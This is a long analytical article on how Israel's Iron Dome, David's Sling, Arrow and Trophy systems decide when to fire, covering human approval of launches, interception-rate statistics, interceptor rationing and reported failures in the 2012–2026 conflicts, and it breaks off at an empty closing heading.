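# Iron Dome and automated decision-making in Israeli air and missile defense

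## Iron Dome: how a rocket is judged and who approves the launch

Iron Dome is an Israeli air defense system that shoots down short-range rockets, artillery shells and drones. The Israeli arms company Rafael developed it with Elta Systems, which makes the radar, and mPrest, which wrote the control software. The Israeli Air Force has operated it since 2011. Its computers predict where each incoming rocket will land, ignore those headed for empty ground and work out how to destroy the rest. A rocket from Gaza can land within a minute of launch, so most of this happens faster than a person could do it. Accounts differ on how much the soldiers operating the system still decide.

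The rockets come mainly from Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza and from Hezbollah in Lebanon. In the 2006 war, before Iron Dome existed, Hezbollah launched 3,970 rockets; 901 landed in population centers and 44 Israelis died, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Israel also faces ballistic missiles and long-range drones from Iran. It defends against these threats in layers, and Iron Dome is the lowest. Above it, David's Sling intercepts medium-range missiles, cruise missiles and drones (Steinwehr 2021, *How Israel's Iron Dome and Iron Beam defense systems work*), and Arrow intercepts heavy ballistic missiles. Israel recently added a laser called Iron Beam, and a system called Trophy protects individual tanks.

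A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves. A weapon with a human on the loop can fire by itself once someone has switched it on. A person supervises and can stop it, but it will fire if that person does nothing. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describe both as standard modes of air defense systems.

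### One rocket, step by step

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a battle management system (the computer and software that use radar tracks to assess threats and plan interceptor launches) and three or four launchers. Each launcher holds up to 20 Tamir interceptor missiles, which cost roughly $40,000 to $50,000 apiece. Five soldiers, including a commanding officer and a technician, typically share a shift in the control trailer, according to Ynet's *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’*.

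The radar detects the rocket and begins to track it. From the track, the software identifies the type of rocket, such as a Qassam or a Fajr, and estimates its path. Natan Barak, then chief executive of mPrest, gave this description in an interview during the fighting of November 2012. Mitchell's *Iron Dome*, reprinted on a New York technology site, includes his remarks. The estimated path ends at the predicted impact point, where the computer expects the rocket to land.

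Predicting where a rocket will land requires an accurate measurement of its speed. In a simplified model with no air drag, where the motor gives the rocket all its speed at once, a rocket launched at speed v and angle θ travels a distance R = v² sin(2θ) / g, where g is 9.81 m/s², and stays in the air for a time T = 2v sin(θ) / g. For a range of 20 km at 45 degrees, v is about 443 m/s and T is about 64 seconds. Range grows with the square of speed, so a 1% error in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about 2%, or 400 m, which at the edge of a town can move it from a field to an apartment block.

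The impact point is harder to predict when a rocket flies on a flatter path. A rocket fired at 20 degrees to the same distance flies for only about 39 seconds, and a one-degree error in the measured angle shifts the predicted impact point by about 830 m. At 45 degrees, a small error in angle hardly matters. Real rockets also burn for a while and lose speed to drag, at rates that vary by type, which is presumably one reason the software classifies them. Longer tracking improves the estimate but leaves less time to intercept. Barak said that precision improves with more time, and that Tel Aviv was therefore easier to defend than Sderot, a town beside Gaza.

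The computer then compares the predicted impact point with protected areas, which people have marked in advance because they are densely populated or have strategic value. The system lets the rocket fly on unless the point lies inside one of these areas, in which case the rocket turns red on the display and the computer searches for a firing plan. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, it evaluates more than 800 possible interceptions per target within a few seconds to find the best match of interceptor, launcher and target. It tries to destroy the rocket outside the protected areas while respecting no-fire zones, limiting damage from the interception and avoiding friendly aircraft. Uzi said that intercepting a rocket above a populated area is still the better choice when no other interception is possible, because falling metal does less harm than a live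 warhead.

The computer recommends one plan and prompts the operator for permission to launch. The operator can approve it, choose another of the suggested plans, or override the computer and assign a particular launcher. The two descriptions differ slightly on what happens after approval. According to Defense Update, firing starts at once. Uzi said that after the operator presses "confirm", the system runs its optimization and picks the moment of launch.

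The Tamir flies toward a planned meeting point and receives updates on the target from the ground. When its own sensor acquires the rocket, the Tamir steers itself the rest of the way and its warhead explodes near the target. According to Uzi, an interceptor that loses contact with the ground can still finish the interception. Before the interception, the crew can also order the missile to destroy itself, and has done so several times.

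### What people fix in advance

Barak said that very few decisions remain once an interception begins, because policymakers, the air force and other agencies have made the others beforehand. They set the protected areas and no-fire zones and decide where to place the batteries. Battery placement has been a political matter from the start. Shapir (2013), in *Lessons from the Iron Dome*, recounts that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) wanted to keep the first battery for bases and other strategic sites. Residents under rocket fire protested, and the government ordered the IDF to protect towns.

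Commanders set an interception policy, the rules on which threats to engage and how many interceptors to use. Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who headed Israel's air defenses in 2018, said that in quiet periods he would intercept threats he would let pass in an emergency, and would fire two interceptors at one threat if necessary. The air force also adjusts how readily the software classifies an ambiguous radar signal as a rocket.

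The crew still has discretion within those rules. An officer named Cohen told Lapidot (2016) that the commander of an interception center has "full operational discretion in accordance with the policies" for the area under protection. In practice, this largely means choosing which rockets to intercept. Captain Dvir, a battery commander, told Israel National News that on a Friday night in 2018 the crew intercepted more than 15 of several dozen rockets and let the others fall in open areas.

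### Does a person always approve?

In Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel’s Iron Dome*, a soldier identified as Elisha said that the crew would not let the system decide alone, and the article adds that a soldier always makes the final decision and pushes the firing switch. Elisha's reason was that a child might be playing in the sand outside a town, where the radar would not detect them. The example is strange because Defense Update describes the operator's display as a digital map of tracks, launchers and impact points, which would not show a child either unless somebody had reported it.

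The manufacturers' account is less categorical. The text Mitchell reprints describes operators pressing "confirm", but it also states that the system "can function automatically" and lets operators intervene. That statement is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation from Barak or Uzi, so it is weak evidence. It is, however, consistent with Barak's claim that at the shortest ranges the battery has less than a second to launch an interceptor. A soldier might be able to press a button in that time, but not weigh a recommendation first.

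In their SIPRI study, Boulanin and Verbruggen likewise wrote that the choice between in-the-loop and on-the-loop operation for missile defense systems such as Iron Dome depends on the type of threat, how imminent it is and the operational circumstances. They warned that information on the rules governing such systems was too scarce for detailed comparison, and they cited no Israeli document on the subject. Neither they nor the manufacturers identify any launch made without an operator's approval.

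Most likely, Iron Dome has an automatic mode and crews ordinarily work with a human in the loop. How often they switch modes, and who authorizes it, is secret. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim that a person always approves the launch, which is a claim about practice made by people with an interest in it. The record of mistaken launches is more informative because it shows what human approval achieves when the computer is wrong.

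### Launches at gunfire and at friendly aircraft

On the night of March 25, 2018, Iron Dome batteries fired about 20 interceptors at machine-gun bullets. Hamas was holding a live-fire exercise in Gaza and no rockets had been launched, but thousands of Israelis ran for shelter, Gross reported in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*. The radar had registered the bullets as ballistic launches toward the Zikim area, just north of Gaza. Haimovich told reporters that neither human nor technical error was to blame. The air force had made the system more sensitive because of unrest along the border, and at a range of five kilometers the crew had five seconds to decide, according to Zitun in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. The Jewish Press quoted Haimovich calling the soldiers' decision "brave, sharp and professional" and saying that the military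 treats Gaza differently from the northern front.

If soldiers did make the decision that night, the approval step worked as intended but did not prevent any launches. The crew had a ballistic track headed for Israeli territory and no time to compare it with anything else. The launches resulted from the air force's earlier decision to raise the sensitivity. Haimovich openly defended that decision, saying that false alarms had to be accepted to avoid missing a real rocket. About two hours after the launches, an Israeli tank fired on two Hamas observation posts.

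Iron Dome has fired on false alarms more than once. Ynet's *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) reports that in November 2015 a battery at Ashkelon fired at gunfire inside Gaza after upgrades had made the system highly sensitive, and the interceptor had to explode in midair. The army blamed another false launch on "incorrect identification", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border*. After a false alarm at Ashkelon in March 2021, the IDF told The Jewish Press (2021) that its crews had fired "in accordance with the policy".

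Mistakes about aircraft are more dangerous. During the fighting of May 2021, an Iron Dome battery shot down an Israeli Skylark, a small surveillance drone. The IDF confirmed the loss and opened an investigation, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones*. Defense Mirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone*, citing the newspaper Haaretz, attributed the error to soldiers who mistook the drone for a hostile aircraft. Small drones seldom carry the transponders that identify larger military aircraft, so the software and the crew have little information to identify them by. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iron Dome's new nemesis* describes a Tamir later destroying another Skylark on the Lebanese border and cites senior officers who speak of several such losses. In 2024 a US Marine officer, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden, said that 40%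 of the drones Israel knocked out were its own. Trevithick (2024), in *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones*, notes that Pruden gave no dates or places, and the figure covers all Israeli forces, not Iron Dome alone.

In May 2021, human supervision prevented an interceptor from hitting an Israeli F-15 fighter. According to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021), the ground crew noticed the danger seconds before impact and ordered the missile to self-destruct. The pilots learned of it only after landing, when they found shrapnel damage. Israel National News relayed a Channel 12 report that the missile was launched at a rocket and locked onto the plane when it entered the area. If that is right, no approval before launch could have caught the error, and only the crew's power to abort the missile could prevent a hit. The IDF called the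 event complex and said the air force was investigating.

### What the interception rate counts

Iron Dome's best-known figure, its interception rate, does not capture errors of this kind. The rate is the share of engaged threats that the system destroyed, so it excludes rockets that the crew deliberately let fall.

According to Shapir, Gaza's armed groups fired 1,506 rockets in November 2012. Of these, 875 fell in open areas, 152 failed, 58 hit built-up areas and Iron Dome intercepted 421. The IDF claimed that Iron Dome intercepted 84% of the rockets it engaged, while the 421 interceptions amount to 28% of all rockets fired. Both figures are correct, and the lower one does not indicate failure, because most of the other rockets threatened nobody. The IDF's rate implies about 500 engagements and therefore some 80 misses, more than the 58 hits in built-up areas. Shapir does not explain the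 gap, though some missed rockets may have landed harmlessly.

| Fighting | Rockets fired | Threatening | Intercepted | Reported rate | Share of all fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 173 | 73 | 56 | 77% | 32% |
| November 2012 | 1,506 | about 500 (implied) | 421 | 84% | 28% |
| Summer 2014 | about 4,500 | about 800 | 735 | 90% | 16% |
| May 2021 | over 4,000 | about 1,500 | 1,428 | 95% (officials: 90%) | about a third |

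The 2012 figures come from Shapir and the later ones from CSIS. All of them depend on how the computer sorts rockets into threatening and harmless. If the computer wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field, the crew does not engage it, and the interception rate does not fall when the rocket hits a house. Justin Bronk, a researcher at the London defense institute RUSI, credited much of Iron Dome's success to this sorting. Its error rate is therefore important, but Israel has not published one.

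After the 2012 and 2014 fighting, critics in the United States studied commercial and private videos of interceptions and concluded that Iron Dome destroyed far fewer rockets than Israel claimed. They attributed the low number of casualties to sirens, shelters and weak warheads. BESA Center (2015), an Israeli research institute, replied that the critics had to be wrong because losses and damage were so much lower in 2014 than in 2006, when Israel had no such defense. The Daily Signal's *What Is This Iron Dome That Is Protecting Israel From Hamas Rockets?* added that blurry footage of smoke trails cannot show whether a warhead was destroyed, and that the IDF confirms interceptions by radar.

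The objection to the videos is fair. The comparison with 2006 proves less than the BESA Center wanted, because the factors the critics named (warning, shelter and the rockets) could differ between the two wars. Shapir, who admires the system, describes a rocket that destroyed an apartment in Rishon Lezion in 2012 while the residents sat unhurt in its protected room. Counting impacts would be a better test than counting casualties. Hundreds of failed interceptions should have left hundreds of impacts in or near towns, so the 58 recorded in November 2012 suggest a high interception rate, if the count is complete. The IDF still holds the radar data that could settle the matter.

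### Saturation

A battery can sustain even a 90% interception rate only up to its saturation point, the number of targets it can engage at once, which is secret. Rockets beyond that number get through. The battery is also limited by the number of interceptors in its launchers, which is 60 for three launchers. If a third of the incoming rockets threaten protected areas, as in November 2012, a full battery can answer a barrage of about 180 rockets using one interceptor per threat, or about 90 using two. Reloading then takes some minutes. According to Israel Today, Hamas had learned to fire as many rockets as possible at once, in the same direction.

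Janes reported that 4,070 rockets were fired in ten days in May 2021, or roughly 400 a day, compared with about 4,500 in the 49 days of the 2014 war, or roughly 90 a day.

Large salvos also leave the operator less time. If thirty threatening rockets arrived within a minute and the crew approved each interception separately, it would have to give an approval every two seconds. Whether the crew can approve a whole group with one press is not public, but either way it would have almost no time to judge any single rocket. Elisha described the work in a barrage as choosing "in a flash" which rockets to take down, so that interceptors remain for those headed toward towns.

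### The upgrades of 2025 and 2026

Heavy salvos have driven Iron Dome's recent development. In *Israel MOD Achieves Major Advancement in Iron Dome Defense System* (2025), Israel's Ministry of Defense announced successful tests against rockets, cruise missiles and drones in March 2025, drawing on lessons from the war then under way. That June, Israel launched Operation Rising Lion against Iran, which responded with barrages. An Iron Dome battery commander later told Ynet, in *Vigilant to threat from Iran*, that the system's current versions differed from those used during the operation.

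A further test series ended in June 2026. Bihler's *Iron Dome's next leap* (2026) reports that the ministry and Rafael said the tests had proved improvements against the pace and scale of heavy fire, while Israel National News' *Major upgrade boosts Iron Dome's ability to counter UAV swarms* (2026) emphasized drone swarms. Crews also ran Iron Dome and the Iron Beam laser together for the first time, controlling both from Iron Dome's battle management center. Greenberg's *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses* (2026) reports that commanders in future deployments are to switch between missile and laser based on the threat, availability and cost. That gives the operator, or the software, another choice to make in the same few seconds. The ministry declined to give technical details of the upgrade, and the interviews that describe the "confirm" button date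 from 2012, so outsiders do not know whether the approval step still works as Uzi described it.

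## David's Sling and Arrow: choosing a layer and rationing interceptors

When Iran fires a ballistic missile at Israel, the Israeli air force has to choose which system will try to stop it and whether to save a scarce interceptor for a later attack. It has faced this choice in two wars. Fabian (2025), in *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting*, counted 550 Iranian missiles in the June 2025 war. In the second war, from February 28 to April 8, 2026, Iran fired about 650 missiles, according to Israeli military figures reported in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026).

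### What each layer can reach

Arrow 3, built by Israel Aerospace Industries, is the top layer and destroys missiles in space. Arrow 2 works inside the atmosphere, reportedly at heights of up to 50 km (Newdick 2026, *Israel’s Arrow 4 Next-Generation Missile Defense Interceptor Has Been Tested*). The United States has also stationed its own system, THAAD, in Israel. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), THAAD operates in the upper atmosphere, as Arrow 2 does.

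David's Sling intercepts at lower altitudes than Arrow. Rafael designed it for weapons launched from roughly 40 to 300 km away, whereas Iranian missiles are launched from about 1,500 km away. Its role grew after it shot down an Iranian ballistic missile in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Iron Dome is the last layer, and crews have used it against debris from Arrow interceptions and, in 2026, against falling warheads.

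Interception height matters most against cluster warheads, which were on about half of the missiles fired in 2026. Such a warhead releases dozens of small bombs (submunitions) at an altitude of 7 to 8 km, according to Ynet's *Why Israel's defense shield failed over Dimona and Arad*. Arrow 3 can destroy the warhead long before that, and most of the debris and submunitions then burn up as they re-enter the atmosphere. After a lower interception, they fall on Israel. Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defenses, said that once the warhead had opened, crews could at best hit large fragments or a small portion of the submunitions.

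By the drag-free formula used earlier for rockets, a missile fired at 45 degrees from 1,500 km away would fly for about nine minutes and climb to about 375 km. It would re-enter the atmosphere, at 100 km, only about 40 seconds before impact. Real flights differ somewhat, but the proportions hold. Defenders therefore have minutes to choose Arrow 3, but well under a minute to try something else if it misses.

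### Who assigns a missile to a layer

The air force commander sets the interception policy, and the Air Defense Command, which operates all the layers, applies it. Calcalist's *Israel needs significantly more Arrow 3 interceptors* says the command makes a "dynamic" decision based on interceptor stocks, battery readiness and the type of threat. Ynet gives much the same account. However, All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (2026) calls the decision "largely automated" and cites Israeli officials as saying that "the system" makes it.

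The evidence for automation is weak. All Israel News does not name an official who used the phrase, and the rest of the passage closely follows Ynet's article, including the prices. Both attribute the decision to the "air defense array". In Hebrew, that is the name of the air force's air defense formation, including its soldiers, so someone may have misread it as the name of an automated system.

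Kochav, who once ran that formation, told The Jerusalem Post that commanders must decide in real time which interceptor suits a threat while taking the inventory into account. Ynet's *לעמוד בשבועות של מתקפות ממושכות* (2026), a Hebrew report from November, likewise states that soldiers have to decide in fractions of a second because the systems are not automatic. A person deciding that fast is probably choosing among options a computer has already worked out, as Iron Dome's operators do, but nobody has publicly described that step for Arrow or David's Sling. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Successful Launch Test of the Arrow Weapon System* (2026), Moshe Patel, who heads Israel's missile defense agency, said that new developments in the Arrow system incorporate artificial intelligence, but he did not explain what it does.

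Governments made one of the largest allocation decisions before the 2026 war began, agreeing that American interceptors would take on most of the ballistic missiles aimed at Israel, officials told The Washington Post (*U.S. bears brunt of Israel’s missile defense, Pentagon assessments show*, 2026). The United States fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors and more than 100 ship-launched interceptors. Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrows and about 90 David's Sling interceptors, some of them at simpler weapons from Yemen and Lebanon. The Pentagon's spokesman said the two countries had shared the burden equitably.

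Several systems can also engage the same missile. The Algemeiner's *IDF Probes Whether Houthis Used Iranian Cluster Bomb-Bearing Missile* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the military fired five interceptors at one missile from Yemen, using systems including THAAD, Arrow, David's Sling and Iron Dome. A fragment still landed in a backyard in central Israel.

### Two interceptors each, or one?

Firing two interceptors at every missile better protects the people each missile threatens, but it can be worse for the country as a whole. Suppose 120 interceptors face 100 missiles, and each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. These numbers are invented because the real ones are secret. The chance that both interceptors fired at a missile miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If crews fire two at each missile until they run out, they cover 60 missiles, of which 2.4 get through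 on average, and have no interceptors left for the other 40.

| Firing rule | Missiles engaged | Expected to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two per missile until none are left | 60 | 60 × 0.04 + 40 = 42.4 |
| One per missile, plus a second for 20 chosen in advance | 100 | 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.04 = 16.8 |
| One per missile, plus a second only after a miss | 100 | about 5 |

The first interceptor fired at a missile prevents 0.8 of a hit on average and the second only 0.16, so as long as some missiles would otherwise go unopposed, a second shot at one missile is worth a fifth as much as a first shot at another. It is better still to wait and fire the spare interceptors only at the missiles that the first shots miss, which will be about 20. Israel's layers allow this in principle, with Arrow 3 firing first and a lower system following up, but the second attempt then has to happen in the last seconds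 of flight, at a height where submunitions reach the ground.

A real commander doesn't know that 100 missiles are coming. If the enemy stopped after 50, firing two interceptors at each missile would have let 2 through, while firing one at each would have let 10 through and left 70 interceptors unused. Rationing saves lives in a long war but leads to more deaths in a short one, so the commander has to rely on a forecast of the enemy's stocks and intentions, which no battery computer can supply.

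The model also assumes that misses are independent. If the radar tracks the wrong object, or two interceptors share a fault, the second shot adds little to the chance of an interception.

Israeli officials acknowledged in June 2025 that Israel had to conserve interceptors and was giving priority to dense population centers and strategic infrastructure (Kershner, 2026, *Israel's missile defence system under scrutiny after Iranian attack*). In 2026 the Washington think tank JINSA cited reports that the military was not firing at some missiles in order to save interceptors, according to The Jerusalem Post.

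New stock arrives slowly. A defense source told Calcalist that Israel was firing interceptors it had ordered two or three years earlier. Officials said this delay mattered more than price. Published prices conflict. Ynet and Calcalist give about 1 million shekels ($320,000) for a David's Sling interceptor and just over 2 million shekels (about $650,000) for an Arrow 3, while The New Arab gives about $1 million and at least $2 million to $3 million. The numbers nearly match if one ignores the currency, so a reporter may have confused shekels with dollars. The New Arab's figures look likelier. JNS's *Learn your lesson now* put a David's Sling interceptor at $1 million in 2018. Arms Control Wonk, a specialist blog, doubts the often-repeated price of $4 million for an Arrow 3 but estimates that 34 of them cost more than $100 million, or about $3 million each.

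### Four failures

The air force first used David's Sling in combat on July 23, 2018, against two SS-21 missiles launched inside Syria. The operators had seconds to decide whether the missiles threatened Israel, and they fired two interceptors. One exploded in flight and the other came down in Syria.

The air force's initial inquiry blamed technical malfunctions and found that the crew had not activated the system correctly, according to *David's Sling defense system's debut failed due to technical issues* (Shoval, 2018). The military called the decision-making process correct given the time available, but an unnamed official told Channel 12 that the decision to use David's Sling looked like human error. A JNS commentary suggested that the SS-21's unusual trajectory might explain why radars identified it as a threat to Israel, but the technical findings remain classified.

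In Haifa in June 2025, the failure was in sensing. An Iranian missile separated from its warhead in flight, and crews launched interceptors only at the rear section. The warhead went undetected, no sirens sounded, and it hit a public square, lightly injuring three people. Fabian (2025) reported that the military first suspected a falling interceptor, but its investigation found a "technical failure" of detection. An operator approving those launches would have been relying on a real track of the wrong object, and firing more interceptors at that track would not have helped either.

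An early warning sent to phones had already told people in Haifa to look for shelter. The military said that this prevented worse harm.

On March 1, 2026, a missile hit a shelter in Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and killed nine people after several interceptors missed it. Senior officials told Ynet that none of the interceptors was an Arrow, which they said would have had a significantly higher chance of success (*Arrow system did not fire at missile that killed 9*). Another official insisted that no policy limited the use of interceptors. Israel National News noted that the military had not explained why it held Arrow back.

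The Jerusalem Post later reported that THAAD had missed the missile. That would fit the agreement to rely on American interceptors, but the same article wrongly attributed the miss over Arad to THAAD, so its account of Beit Shemesh needs confirmation. The interceptors are known to have missed. The policy probably also contributed, because it led to the use of a weaker system against the missile, though an unready or badly placed battery could also explain that choice.

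On the evening of March 21, 2026, two missiles with conventional warheads hit the southern towns of Dimona and Arad and wounded about 175 people. Dimona lies eight miles from Israel's main nuclear research center. Calcalist reported that the interceptors that failed to stop the missiles came from David's Sling, which the military had chosen to preserve its Arrow stocks. The military confirmed that David's Sling was used, according to AFP's *Israel's David's Sling system failed to intercept Iranian missiles* (2026). The first reports, including Ynet's *Heavy warhead missiles slam into Dimona and Arad after interceptors failure*, had wrongly blamed Arrow. The Ynet article also described footage of an Iron Dome interceptor making a last attempt to stop a warhead falling at Mach 5 or more.

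The official accounts of the cause are harder to reconcile. AFP reported that the military had confirmed a malfunction. Israel National News reported that the air force's preliminary inquiry had ruled out human error and system failure. Hidabroot's *IDF* quoted Brigadier General Gilad Keinan, the air force's chief of staff, as describing "a chain of glitches" not necessarily caused by an operator. The military called the misses a statistical event. Perhaps the air force means that parts malfunctioned that night but the design is sound. Kochav told Kershner more bluntly that there had been "an operational failure".

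The statistical explanation can be checked roughly. David's Sling stopped two other Qadr missiles that night, so it succeeded against two of four. If the misses were unrelated, as the air force maintains, and the system had a 92% chance of stopping each missile, it would miss at least two of four about 3% of the time. With an 80% chance, it would do so about 18% of the time. One such night could be bad luck in a war that had lasted three weeks, but the result fits better with a lower success rate against these missiles than the system's overall rate.

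The interceptors failed, then, and their failure mattered because of how the policy used David's Sling. Nobody has reported a sensor failure, and the air force denies that there was human error.

### What the air force counted and what critics added

The Israeli air force said that by March 22, 2026, Iran had fired about 440 ballistic missiles and Israel had intercepted 92% of them. The defense ministry had put the interception rate for June 2025 at 86%, Binnie reported for Janes in *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*.

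A 92% interception rate means about 35 missiles were not intercepted, yet a military spokesman counted only four direct hits. Cluster warheads probably account for most of the difference. Federico Borsari, a defense analyst at the Centre for European Policy Analysis, used military statements to count nine single-warhead hits and 30 cases involving cluster warheads by March 27, he told The New Arab. Together these are about 8% of the missiles fired by then, which suggests that the air force counts a cluster warhead that opens over Israel as a failed interception. Borsari called the official data fragmentary.

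The rate also omits damage from successful low-altitude interceptions. A security official complained to Calcalist that shrapnel was hitting sites all over Israel and that hardly anyone was counting the damage. The official wanted more Arrow 3 interceptors and argued that no upgrade of David's Sling could replace them. Yet Calcalist's *Why David’s Sling missed* describes the wider use of David's Sling as more a necessity than a choice, given what Israel had ordered years before.

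The military denied throughout that it was running out of interceptors. Officials told Fabian (2026), in *IDF indicates that it's not running 'critically low' on missile interceptors*, that it had used fewer than planned. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized by The Jerusalem Post (2026), reported that Israel was limiting its use of Arrow and relying on upgraded lower-layer systems. These claims are compatible, since a military that rations its best interceptors will have some left. After Beit Shemesh, the military also flatly denied that any policy limited interceptor use. That denial is harder to accept, because Ynet reports that stocks help shape the commander's policy.

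Some outside estimates of interceptor use were too high. Drop Site News' *Israeli Missile Interceptors Have Dwindled to “Double Digits”* cited a RUSI analysis according to which Israel had used 122 of its 150 Arrows by March 24. RUSI expected the rest to be gone by the end of the month, but the Pentagon later reported that fewer than 100 Arrows had been fired, which undercuts that forecast. For the 2025 war, Arms Control Wonk used a more cautious method, identifying interceptors in a Jordanian photographer's videos by their burn times and launch directions. It counted a minimum of 34 Arrow 3s, about nine Arrow 2s and 39 THAADs.

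### The David's Sling upgrade and Arrow 4

American interceptor stocks now constrain Israel too. Officials told The Washington Post that the United States had used about half its THAAD interceptors, and CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warns that smaller stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions.

Israel has responded partly by extending the range of David's Sling. According to Avitan (2026), in *Israel upgrades David's Sling air defense system, extends interception range*, Bloomberg reported the upgrade on November 20, 2026, and an unnamed air force official said that Israel could now counter more kinds of ballistic missiles and withstand weeks of attacks. These claims have not yet been tested in war. Uzi Rubin, who oversaw Israel's first national missile defense program, told Bloomberg that the early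 systems were meant for a few threats, not hundreds or thousands, and that Israel now needed cheap interceptors. Israel's Ministry of Defense had announced an earlier successful upgrade in *David's Sling Weapon System Successfully Completes Complex Test Series* (2026), less than six weeks before the misses at Dimona and Arad.

Scheer (2026) reported in *Israel says tests of new Arrow-4 missile defence system a success* that the ministry announced a successful test of Arrow 4 on December 2 and said it was working to speed the missile toward serial production. Arrow 4 is to replace Arrow 2 and offer more flexibility against missiles that maneuver as they descend. Newdick notes that the ministry did not disclose when the test took place, what the target was or whether the missile intercepted anything.

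## Trophy tank protection and the Iron Beam laser

Rafael's Trophy is an active protection system, a device on a vehicle that detects and destroys incoming anti-tank weapons. Rafael designed it to fire without human approval because a tank crew under fire from across the street has only a fraction of a second to respond. A soldier in an Iron Dome trailer usually has at least a few seconds to approve a launch. Rafael's Iron Beam laser also allows more time than Trophy. Its shots cost only a few dollars each, which weakens the reason for not intercepting rockets that would land harmlessly.

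### How Trophy stops a grenade

Trophy's small radars, mounted on the vehicle, detect an incoming object. The computer classifies it, mainly by speed and trajectory, and calculates whether it will hit the vehicle. If it will, a launcher fires small metal balls at the object, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The balls should destroy the warhead or set it off early, and the tank's armor has to absorb whatever still reaches it. Trophy also calculates the shooter's position and reports it to the crew.

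Trophy's impact test resembles Iron Dome's, except that the protected area is the vehicle. By that rule, Trophy would not intercept a grenade that was going to miss the tank and land among soldiers beside it.

A grenade fired from 50 m away at 250 m/s arrives in 0.2 seconds. A person needs about that long to react to a flash of light, and Trophy has to detect, classify and hit the grenade in the same time. A missile fired from 4 km away at the same speed would take 16 seconds, long enough for a crew member to press a button if the radar detected it early. But the crew cannot know which attack will come next, and a system that waited for approval would fail at close range.

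The same constraint applies to every system of this kind. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen identified 17 models that physically stop incoming weapons, seven of them in use, and found that all 17 were designed to run the whole engagement on their own. They also cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 m away. A missile travelling at 250 m/s covers 75 m in 0.3 seconds, so the estimate must be based on a much faster weapon or include time for other steps, such as tracking.

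### What the crew still controls

Crews normally switch Trophy on for a whole operation, such as a vehicle's journey, a speaker told the ICRC meeting. It then fires at any object that meets its criteria. The people inside can override it or shut it down, but they can hardly stop a particular shot. During the first combat interception, on the Gaza border in 2011, the crew did not understand what had happened until it was over, Rafael vice president Michael Lurie recalled in JNS's *‘We’re supposed to be dead’*. Trophy therefore fits the term "human on the loop" only loosely, because the crew supervises the system over hours rather than each engagement. The crew's main decision is whether to have it on in a street where infantry or residents may be close to the tank.

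When Trophy is mounted on an unmanned vehicle, nobody is aboard to shut it down. Boulanin and Verbruggen, citing the ICRC meeting, wrote that published details suggest Trophy will shut down if such a vehicle loses contact with its operator. According to the meeting's summary, however, the speaker said only that the system "should not be used" when communications are unreliable and that an operator who let it run anyway would be accountable. That is a rule an operator can break, not an automatic cutoff. The reported shutdown needs confirmation from Rafael or the military.

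### The danger to people nearby

The US military held off on adopting active protection systems for years, partly because it was concerned about civilians and friendly troops. Many such systems use explosive rounds. Trophy fires metal balls, which carry less risk, but the incoming grenade's warhead may still explode a few meters from anyone walking beside the tank.

The speaker at the ICRC meeting said that nobody had reported any civilian casualties from Trophy. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the same about the 2014 Gaza war, but their source is the same meeting, so the two statements count as one. The lack of reports is also weak evidence, because few people could distinguish wounds caused by Trophy's metal balls from those caused by the incoming grenade after a street battle. Boulanin and Verbruggen also note that outsiders know little about the system's effects on bystanders.

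American tests provide better evidence of how well Trophy protects the tank. In the first phase, which ended in September 2017, Trophy countered most of the weapons fired at it under basic range conditions, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office. The office cautioned that most shots targeted a bare hull and turret, that plain steel plates stood in for the tank's complex armor, and that the Army relied heavily on contractors to set the system up.

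The second phase was more realistic. DOT&E reported that by September 2019 the Army and Marine Corps had completed 62 live-fire tests, some with rain, background clutter or concrete walls, and that Army personnel ran the system without the contractor's help. A platoon also drove and fired its Trophy-equipped tanks at Fort Bliss in Texas. Testers then fired four inert grenades to check that the system was still calibrated. However, the exercise could not simulate casualties from Trophy in real time, which made it harder to work out how crews and platoons should fight with it. The Army had ordered Trophy for four tank brigades before this phase was complete. Neither summary includes figures on the danger to people outside the tank.

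Most of what outsiders know about Trophy's combat record comes from Rafael. Lurie told JNS, apparently in 2021, that the system had run for more than a million hours and saved many lives. He did not say how many interceptions, misses or false launches there had been, and without those figures the hours are weak evidence of reliability. The Israeli military reported far fewer armored vehicle losses in Gaza in 2014 than in Lebanon in 2006, but the enemy and the terrain also differed.

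### From defense to return fire

Lurie said Trophy "will create targets not only for itself, but for others." Under the plans Lurie described, Trophy would pass the shooter's position to a military network, where software would pick the best weapon to fire back, perhaps another tank or a helicopter.

Return fire would matter more for human control than intercepting grenades does. If the system gets the shooter's position wrong, the tank could fire a shell into an apartment next door, whereas an error in the impact test wastes a shot or leaves the tank unprotected. There is also less time pressure to justify automation, since the tank has already survived the first shot. Lurie did not say who would approve the return fire.

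### Attack from above and the added AI

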